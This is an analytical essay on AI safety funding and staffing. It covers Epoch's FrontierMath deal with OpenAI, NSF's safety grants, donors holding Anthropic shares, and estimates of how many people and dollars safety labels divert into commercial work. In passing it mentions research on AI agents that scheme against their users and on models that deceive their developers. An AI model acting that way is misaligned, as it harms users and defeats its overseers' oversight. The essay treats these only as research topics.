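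OpenAI, not Open Philanthropy, paid for the 300 problems. That payment may even have benefited Open Philanthropy, if it covered salaries that grants would otherwise have paid. But the grants did pay for the staff and the reputation that made Epoch worth hiring.

### Do capability tests become training targets?

Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Critics wanted the agreement in writing, and one offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was genuine, though Epoch hadn't yet confirmed it independently. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

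But a company can benefit from a test without training on it. Engineers choosing between forty small experimental models can run all forty on the problems and keep the approach that scores best. They couldn't do that if an outside body held the test and graded only finished models. The critics' main concern was that a company's researchers can learn which ideas are working from a hard, well-made test that the company can run whenever it likes.

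Holding back 50 solutions protects the public from a false score, because a model that had memorised answers would do worse on problems whose answers it had never seen. But a model that had really become better at mathematics would do well on those problems too, so the holdout does nothing to prevent faster progress.

Defenders replied that companies already have a vast supply of hard problems and that the world benefits from knowing how capable models are. One person who explained the critics' argument in detail still thought FrontierMath did more good than harm. He cared more about how abruptly powerful AI arrives than about when it arrives, and he didn't see how a mathematics test would change how abrupt the arrival is.

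The tests most likely to become targets are probably those that measure something customers want. A company has a commercial reason to want higher scores in mathematics or programming, but not on a test of whether models help novices make a biological weapon. Tests of general laboratory skill fall in between, because that skill interests drug companies but worries biosecurity experts. A funder can usually tell in advance which kind of test it is paying for by asking who would want to publicize a high score.

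On 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), all from Epoch, announced Mechanize, a company that would make simulated workplaces, tests and data to train AI agents to do people's jobs. They noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year and said they wanted to automate all labour as soon as possible. Their investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot. Dyos (2025) reported the angry reaction to Besiroglu in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022 and had apologised for the secrecy around FrontierMath three months before the announcement.

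Mechanize's founders said exactly what they wanted to do, so the company did not misuse a safety label. Critics complained that charitable grants had paid for the experience and contacts the founders took with them. Some also suspected that the founders had begun the work while Epoch still employed them. Nobody produced firm evidence of this, and the person who pressed the point conceded that Open Philanthropy had not knowingly funded the company.

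Grants for salaries always carry the risk that the recipient will later do harmful work. If a funder pays a researcher for three years and the researcher then builds something harmful, the research published in those years is still available. The net loss is the grant's contribution to the later harm minus the value of that research. Someone who can found a company with famous investors could probably have learned the same skills elsewhere, which reduces the harm attributable to the grant.

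It was harder for donors to tell whether Epoch itself had changed, because outsiders struggled to separate the organisation's position from those of its director and the people leaving. One outsider asked whether a nonprofit that raises money on one understanding and then changes its mind should offer to return what it hasn't spent, but didn't accuse Epoch of changing its mind in this way.

Epoch's own promises were to tell future contributors, before they agreed to take part, who was paying and who would have access to their work. An Epoch employee who was asked about another test then in development guessed that it would stay private and under Epoch's control as far as feasible, but said this was not a commitment. Meanwhile, OpenAI had commissioned another set of even harder mathematics problems.

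### What a government safety programme paid for

Open Philanthropy also gave $5 million to a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds much of the country's basic research. The programme was to spend $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy filed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, was broad. It mentioned systems that competently pursue unintended goals, and methods for inspecting a model's internal logic, both of which matter a great deal for loss of control. It also mentioned health care, criminal justice and finance, and it counted reliability as a kind of safety.

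Before the call went out, people in the field disagreed about the likely effects of the funding. One sceptic predicted that it would go mainly to academics in neighbouring subjects who could relabel their existing research as safety. Oliver Habryka expected it to do more harm than good, partly because people he knew had found that government grants distorted their research. Supporters accepted that some of the money would be wasted but hoped that NSF's prestige would attract good researchers.

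NSF published a short summary of each of the 11 projects in the first round, worth $10.9 million in total. They sort roughly as follows:

| Main subject | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots, power grids and other physical systems | 5 | Stress tests for self-driving software; a supervisor that watches a robot and steps in |
| General methods for learning systems in unfamiliar conditions | 4 | Detecting data unlike anything seen in training; reinforcement learning with safety guarantees |
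| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard's work on keeping systems such as ChatGPT to their intended behaviour; checks on generated sequences |

The Harvard project fits catastrophic risk best, since it covers both near-term and long-term safety. The other generative project, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, fits less well because its summary lists alignment with human values alongside preventing bias and building public trust. None of the 11 summaries mentions inspecting a model's internal logic.

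The five projects on physical systems are mostly reliability work, which carmakers and utilities have good reasons to want. Taylor Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, says one of them could help transport, space exploration, health care and power infrastructure. The four general projects could serve either reliability or the reduction of catastrophic risk. For example, a method that warns when a system meets conditions it wasn't trained for would help delivery robots first, though it might one day help people supervise a dangerous model.

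A paragraph is weak evidence about a project that runs for years, and the fuller abstracts aren't always better. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, which describes a later award, opens by repeating the call for proposals almost word for word. Applicants naturally use the funder's vocabulary, so readers can learn little about the work from seeing the right phrases.

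Open Philanthropy's $5 million was as useful as $5 million spent only on research relevant to catastrophic risk if a dollar of the reliability research does a twelfth as much to reduce that risk as a dollar of the relevant kind. This estimate assumes that the second round resembled the first, that all awards were the same size, that the $5 million was part of the $20 million, and that NSF's share would otherwise have done nothing about catastrophic risk. On those assumptions, two elevenths of the $20 million, or about $3.6 million, went to relevant research. The other $16.4 million would have to do as much as $1.4 million of relevant research to make up the difference.

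That threshold is low, and the programme may well have met it. The calculation depends heavily on its last assumption and on the programme needing Open Philanthropy's money to exist. People involved in setting it up called that support essential. If NSF would have run the same programme alone, the $5 million paid for only its own share of the relevant work, about $900,000.

Most of the awards were labeled as safety grants but funded work mainly about reliability, which the call for proposals openly included. A professional grantmaker could learn this from the terms, but a small donor who saw only the grant's heading, or a student who chose a supervisor by it, was more likely to be misled.

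Other joint programmes have stayed closer to catastrophic risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of a combined total of more than $5 million from a fund linked to the industry's own safety body. Apollo Research was funded to develop ways to detect agents that scheme against their users, and the California Institute of Technology to spot dangerous proteins that imitate known threats. The fund had asked for proposals on specific dangers, such as biological and cyber attacks, which makes it less likely to fund work on self-driving cars.

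### Donors who own Anthropic shares

By early 2026 Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and employees were selling $6 billion of their shares. Much of this money is likely to go to AI safety. Critics worry that the groups meant to watch Anthropic will come to depend on people who got rich from it.

Anthropic employees share an employer, friends, sources of news and often the same advisers on giving, so their donations can favor the same kinds of work without anyone giving an order. They may be more willing to fund evaluations that fit Anthropic's policies, or alignment research that also improves its models, than a group that wants the company stopped. Even if every donor is sincere, after a few years the groups they favor have grown and the others haven't, and newcomers learn what "AI safety" means from the groups that are hiring.

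Critics compare this with drug companies that pay for research on their own drugs. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but an institute that depends on the money will find it hard to announce that a drug doesn't work.

Giving shares away doesn't fully solve the problem either. If a foundation held $1 billion in Anthropic stock, a law that cut the company's value by 20% would cost the foundation $200 million in future grants. Even entirely unselfish managers might therefore hesitate to give $2 million to the group campaigning for that law. Selling the stock first would remove that reason to hesitate.

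The obvious reply is that a community is simply funding what it believes in. Anthropic has thousands of employees with different opinions, and some may support groups that want a pause, just as some drug company employees give to critics of their industry. The critic who raised the worry accepted this but argued that it still applies if donors lean the same way on average. Another participant thought the lean began earlier, when Anthropic chose whom to hire.

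Money from governments and older foundations could also weaken the effect, but it isn't always separate from company money. The UK's AI Security Institute has brought support for its Alignment Project to £27 million and announced the first 60 awards. The project's partners include Canadian and British public bodies as well as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

The critic who raised this worry also made predictions that people can check by about 2031. If the worry is right, money from Anthropic shares should supply more than 40% of funding for safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on AI development should grow more slowly than other groups. The worry is wrong if sources outside the industry supply more than half of the funding and groups produce findings that lead to binding limits on Anthropic. The first prediction will be awkward to score because the critic didn't have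 figures for the starting point. Slow growth would also be ambiguous, since a group can fail to raise money because its work is poor.

None of this would be misallocation in the strict sense, because a donor who thinks Anthropic's approach to safety is right and pays for more of it has got what they wanted. But other donors and applicants may mistake the resulting list of well-funded groups for an impartial judgement about which work reduces risk.

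### What funders can ask for

A donor to a company can at least ask for a commitment about the whole safety budget instead of the donated part. In the example at the start, the donor could promise $4 million on condition that the team's total spending reached $14 million. The company might have planned to spend $14 million anyway, so the condition works best when the donor has budgets from several earlier years and pays in instalments.

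With tests and datasets, the contract matters more than the budget. Epoch's critics wanted it to refuse any agreement that hides a funder from contributors, and to set written limits on how its problems are used. A written limit should cover how often a company may run a test, as well as whether it may train on it. One critic suggested asking every nonprofit whether it has an undisclosed funder, and accepting "can't reply" as an answer. A group bound to secrecy could give that answer honestly, and the donor would learn that it might have a hidden funder.

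The written conditions in NSF's call ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. This excludes the crudest mislabeling, but a forum reader noticed that the call still allows work that helps safety directly and capability even more. Applicants had to include a safety plan and a plan for testing their methods, and no required section covered what else the results might make possible. A funder could require one more page on who would use the result first and whether it would make a model more powerful or only better controlled.

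Outside review helps if reviewers judge whether a project is likely to reduce catastrophic risk. NSF usually sends a proposal to between three and ten outside experts in its field. Experts on vehicle safety can tell whether a vehicle project is sound, but probably not whether it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe and read the reviews, but NSF alone made the decisions. The two funders could have asked for a separate relevance score, or funded only projects that met a minimum score for relevance.

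The OpenAI grant needed outside reviewers for a different reason. When Open Philanthropy made it, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this on the page announcing the grant. That was unusually frank, and it lets readers judge for themselves how much to trust the decision, but it doesn't replace a second opinion from someone without those ties.

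Open Philanthropy also planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, to assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did and whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk. Published findings are hard to find, and the fullest public account may be Moskovitz's replies on a forum years later.

NSF's programme should leave a better record. Its grantees must report every year to NSF and the private funders, and must produce a public summary within 120 days of each project's end. The smaller awards from the first round last up to three years and the larger ones up to four, so the first summaries should be appearing about now. Someone could read all 11 to check whether the work applied only to robots and power grids or turned out to be useful for controlling more dangerous systems.

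## How large the diversion might be

Nobody appears to have counted the people or money that misleading safety labels have diverted. The closest attempt came from a researcher who reviewed the profiles of 647 people from nine advanced AI safety fellowships, including MATS, and made a quick estimate that about 30 of them (4.5%) worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. That figure excludes people on explicit safety teams, where anyone diverted by a false label would be.

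We can still get a rough idea of the size from published numbers, as long as we keep track of which inputs are guesses.

### Counting the field

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess.

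His list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, plus 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind. That makes 110 people at frontier companies, a tenth of the field.

The company figures are probably too low. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and McAleese agreed that he might be underestimating. The 70 or so former fellows who may have joined Anthropic's safety staff would alone exceed his estimate for that staff. Another reader noticed that his estimates for earlier years had risen between the two versions and suggested that the current count might need to rise by 50–100%.

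The count also depends on labels. An academic pointed out that McAleese had counted people at organisations known for AI safety, so the count left out university researchers who do the same work under another name and included some staff who do other work.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote in March that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 such people among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The summary puts about 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

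Six months earlier, McAleese had put the number of safety staff at OpenAI at 25, not 200. The company was growing quickly, but most of the eightfold difference must come from what each of them counted as safety. Mentat notes that the word could cover alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, policy, and "trust and safety", which deals with people who abuse a product. Someone who took a trust-and-safety job to stop fraud wasn't diverted from work on catastrophic risk, so we can't treat the extra 175 people as mislabeled, although some may be.

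### Where fellows go next

MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. According to the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad goals), 29% did alignment research independently, and 1.4%, or one person, worked on capability. Two more people who chose capability answered too late to be counted, and including them would raise that share to 3 out of 74, or 4%.

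People who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. About 84 didn't respond, and if a tenth of those worked on capability, the true figure would be 6%. A MATS staff member has since put the ratio of safety jobs to capability jobs among its alumni at eight to one, which means about 11% of those jobs are in capability.

*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. The programme has trained 446 fellows. MATS also surveyed alumni in late 2025 and got 123 replies, but the results on employers are hard to use. In the most recent group, 94% of respondents are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier company. Someone on a company's safety team might count as both, but so much overlap looks more like a problem with how the answers were coded. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were more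 likely to answer.

Even a survey that everyone answered would miss diversion if it asked people to categorize their own work. Suppose a former fellow joins a company's alignment team and spends the year getting its chatbot to follow formatting instructions. That person will probably tick "alignment", and so will a colleague who investigates whether the model is deceiving its developers. To tell them apart, MATS would have to ask what each had worked on and have someone else classify the answers.

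### What companies publish as safety research

Papers are better evidence than job titles because outsiders can read them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts each paper into the best-fitting category and discusses why a company might want that kind of research.

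| Category | Papers | Commercial reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Strong for methods that are ready to use, weak for speculative ones |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, since understanding a model may help engineers improve it |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Strong, since customers can then use AI where mistakes are costly |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Mainly reputation and regulation |
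| Honesty | 3 | Fairly strong, though some of the research is very theoretical |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Weak, since the remedies may make a model less useful |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some, partly because of privacy law |
| Safer alternatives to present methods | 2 | Weak |
| Building misaligned models to study | 1 | Weak, and the results might invite regulation |

The researchers found no papers on controlling untrusted AI systems or on the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other, though their search missed related work by DeepMind.

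Human feedback and robustness, the areas where product teams have the most to gain, account for 41 of the 80 papers. If half of those 41 mainly served the product, about a quarter of all the papers would be mislabeled. The half is a guess, since Delaney and colleagues didn't try to estimate that share, and they only included papers they considered relevant to preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. Their human feedback category ranges from techniques used in every chatbot to *debate*, a method customers aren't asking for, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

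The mapping also misses research that companies keep private, especially on robustness, where a paper might help attackers. One reader checked the classifications in a familiar area. Replying to Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the mapping, the reader assumed that the data were "fairly noisy". Some of the gaps may have narrowed, since Anthropic now lists control and deliberately misaligned models among the subjects its fellows can study.

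In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger sample and had nearly the opposite worry. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and used a language model to identify 1,178 about "safety and reliability". When credit for joint papers was divided, these made up about 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'.

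We can't use a category that combines safety with reliability to measure how much reliability work is labeled as safety. But Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks in products already on the market, such as medical use, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Only 4% of company papers matched. The researchers think companies neglect these harms partly for commercial reasons and partly because they are preoccupied with existential risk.

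If company safety teams mostly wrote about making products reliable, we would expect more papers on medical errors and invented facts. The 4% is therefore some evidence against the most cynical view of these teams, but not strong evidence. A company can fix its chatbot without writing a paper, and a paper on human feedback can improve a product without mentioning either topic.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 analysis, used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title as safety, capability or something else. It concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone who looked only at recent work might rank the company level with OpenAI. But a title is itself a label, so this method measures how companies present their research. It also gives a short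 blog post the same weight as a year-long project, which the analysis describes as its biggest fault.

### An estimate in people

The number of people whom false labels have kept from more useful work is

*N × c × m × b*

where *N* is the number of safety-motivated people in the field, *c* is the share of them in safety-labeled jobs at frontier companies, *m* is the share of that work that is mislabeled, and *b* is the share of the people doing the mislabeled work who would have reduced risk more elsewhere if they had known what the job was.

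| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N*, people | 1,100 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Low is McAleese's count; the others are adjustments to it |
| *c*, in labeled company jobs | 10% | 20% | 25% | Low is from McAleese's list; the others are guesses checked against Olson's count |
| *m*, mislabeled | 5% | 25% | 50% | Guesses |
| *b*, better elsewhere | 25% | 50% | 80% | Guesses |
| Result | about 1 | 50 | 300 | |

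At the growth rates McAleese found, a field of 1,100 people in September 2025 would have grown to about 1,400 a year later. Raising that by 50–100%, as his reader suggested, gives 2,100 to 2,800. The field count is only a proxy for the number of people motivated by reducing catastrophic risk, because some staff at safety organisations just like the work.

In the middle case, 400 safety-motivated people hold company jobs labeled as safety work, slightly more than the 373 people in Olson's count. Some of those 373 surely had other motives, but the companies have kept hiring since March. In the high case, the number is 750, about twice Olson's count.

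The best available estimate of *m* is the rough calculation from the company papers, which gave a quarter. That lies between the fractions implied by the two sides in the argument over the Anthropic Fellows Program. Someone who trusts the teams might put *m* at 5%.

The last input, *b*, is the hardest to estimate. People with offers from frontier companies tend to have other good options, which suggests a high *b*. But safety nonprofits have few vacancies, and some people would have taken the company job for the salary anyway, which suggests a low one.

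Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows which guess matters most:

| Input changed | Result at its low value | Result at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 28 | 75 |
| *c* | 25 | 63 |
| *m* | 10 | 100 |
| *b* | 25 | 80 |

Varying the share of mislabeled work changes the estimate tenfold, while varying the other inputs changes it by about a factor of three. Someone who thinks 90% of company safety work mainly helps to sell models would get an estimate of 180 people with the other inputs unchanged.

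The low and high cases require all four inputs to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose instead that each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, that the errors are independent, and that each input follows a lognormal distribution (so it is as likely to be more than twice its median as less than half of it). The result has an 80% chance of falling between about 5 and 90, with a median near 20. The median is below the middle case because the low guesses are proportionally further from the middle guesses than the high ones are. The errors probably aren't independent, since a person who thinks company safety work is mostly product work is also likely to think that nonprofits do better. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider.

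A modest study would narrow this range a lot. If reviewers examined the work done in 100 randomly chosen safety jobs and judged 25 of the jobs to be mislabeled, the range for *m* would be about 17% to 33%, allowing for sampling error. The middle case would then be 33 to 67 people. The reviewers would need access to the companies and would have to agree on what counts as safety work, which people have sometimes failed to do even for a single paper.

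### Harm and offsets

The number of people in the wrong jobs doesn't measure how much risk results. If 50 people would each have done a typical researcher's work elsewhere and now contribute nothing, the field loses 50 researcher-years every year. If their present work is half as useful as that alternative, it loses 25.

Some of the mislabeled work may also do harm by speeding up capability. The MATS staff member who gave the eight-to-one ratio thought that one typical new safety researcher does enough good to offset about 100 new capability researchers, and that 10 was also a reasonable guess. Using 10, the loss from 50 people doing only capability work rises from 50 researcher-years to 55. Most of the damage is still the safety research they aren't doing. That would change if a few of them invented something as useful to the companies as human feedback has been, because an average is a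 poor guide to the effect of rare breakthroughs.

False labels also draw some people away from more harmful jobs. In the middle case, 100 safety-motivated people do mislabeled work, and 50 of them had no better use for their time. Suppose 20 of those 50 would otherwise have trained larger models, but now do harmless product work on a "safety" team. If avoiding ten researcher-years of capability work is worth one researcher-year of safety work, this reduces the net loss from 50 researcher-years to 48.

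This offset would cancel the loss only if a year of training models did two and a half times as much harm as a year of safety research does good. Someone who believes that a few hundred people drive all frontier AI progress might accept that ratio for the very best engineers. It seems too high for most others, and the offset shrinks further because the company would usually hire somebody else to train the model.

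The estimate leaves out people who moved to a company because of its reputation, knowing that the job itself was capability work. It also leaves out organisations that nobody founded because donors could not tell good work from bad.

### A rougher estimate in money

Estimates of the field's total funding are poor. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, a secondary source from January 2026, gives $150 million to $400 million a year. Another Longterm Wiki page gives $110 million to $130 million for 2024, based on an overview of AI safety funding.

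Government money is hard to add to these totals because it is often committed for several years at once. Delaney and colleagues mention £59 million from ARIA, a British government research agency, for a programme on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, which exceeds some estimates of the entire field's funding in 2024.

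The same kind of multiplication works for money:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual funding meant to reduce catastrophic risk | $110m | $250m | $400m |
| Share that pays for mislabeled work | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Share of that with a better use | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Misallocated each year | $0.6m | $12.5m | $96m |

Only the first row is based on data, and the data are secondhand. The shares are lower for mislabeled work than for jobs because specialist grantmakers read proposals and can ask questions. Broad programmes such as the National Science Foundation's may do worse, at least for donors who don't read the terms.

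The share of mislabeled work again changes the result most, by a factor of 15. The $12.5 million lost each year in the middle case would pay for more than 80 grants of the Transformative AI Fund's typical size. If wealth from Anthropic stock raised the field's funding tenfold and the shares in the table stayed the same, that loss would be $125 million a year. Those shares might well change, because new donors know less and established grantmakers would have more proposals to read.

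The table doesn't include what companies spend on their own safety teams, since most of that was never charitable money. It also leaves out the cost of training people who end up in mislabeled jobs, which is small compared with the value of the work they would otherwise have done. Longterm Wiki puts this cost at $5,000 to $40,000 per career change, depending on the programme, so training 50 people would cost between $250,000 and $2 million.

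### Compared with the field and the companies

In the middle case, a field of 2,000 would lose 50 people, or 2.5%. That equals the combined technical staff of METR and Apollo Research in 2025, which McAleese listed as 31 and 19. In the high case, the field would lose 10% of its people.

Another 50 capability staff would make little difference to the companies. They had more than 11,000 employees in March, though many don't build models. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's vacancies and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. If 5,000 of the 11,000 employees work on making models more capable, which is a guess, 50 more would add 1%. A reader of McAleese's analysis thought capability staff were growing by 30–40% a year. At 30%, the companies would add 50 in about twelve days.

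If diversion matters, it is mainly because safety research loses people and money, and much less because the companies gain them. Correcting job titles might help an outsider who wants more evaluators, but it will do almost nothing to slow capability research.

More people may leave safety work knowingly than because of a false label. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships in 2026. If 4.5% of them took jobs at frontier companies outside the safety teams, as in the analysis of alumni profiles, that would be 90 to 110 people. They would be taking jobs with accurate titles, so better labels wouldn't keep them in safety work. Many of the 2026 programmes are shorter or less selective than the nine in that analysis, so the percentage may not apply to them.

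### Whether other problems matter more

Some people in the field think concern about diversion distracts from larger problems. Thomas Kwa, who defended the Anthropic fellowship, didn't count safety research's contribution to capabilities among the biggest issues. He thought it was more important to get companies to accept safety policies and to make any progress on alignment at all. He did include safety-washing among the biggest issues, by which he meant papers that use "alignment" as a buzzword and companies that present work their product needed anyway as safety. Both could mislead applicants, so his ranking doesn't entirely dismiss diversion.

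These estimates partly support the view that company commitments matter more. If the four companies in Olson's count had raised their safety staff from 3.4% of 11,000 employees to 5%, they would have added 177 people, more than three times the middle estimate of the loss. Even if a quarter of the new jobs were mislabeled, about 130 would still be real safety jobs. A promise of computing power could be worth even more, as the researchers who joined OpenAI's Superalignment team had hoped.

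These commitments may also be easier to check than job descriptions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. An evaluator could see a large shift in computing power within months, while a safety team can gradually move into product work without changing any number the company reports. But a company could meet a commitment to spend more on safety by defining safety loosely, so accurate labels matter for these commitments too.

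The other rival explanation for slow progress is that the research is very hard. If nobody has a workable plan for controlling systems much smarter than people, as Carlsmith believes, then 2.5% more researchers won't produce one. On that view, most of the 50 would have failed in their better jobs too, so the expected loss is small.

But research is spread unevenly, and a few people can matter a lot in a neglected area. McAleese listed 11 people at organisations that specialise in controlling untrusted AI systems and 11 at groups that study how AI systems interact. The true totals are higher, because companies and government institutes also employ people on these subjects, but 50 more researchers would still be a very large addition to either area.

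Reviews of hiring in the field report many promising beginners but a shortage of experienced researchers to mentor them, so the size of the loss depends heavily on whom the labels divert. If a mislabeled job takes an experienced researcher who could have supervised four beginners who now have no mentor, the field loses the work of up to five people. A recent graduate in the same job might not have found a safety job otherwise.
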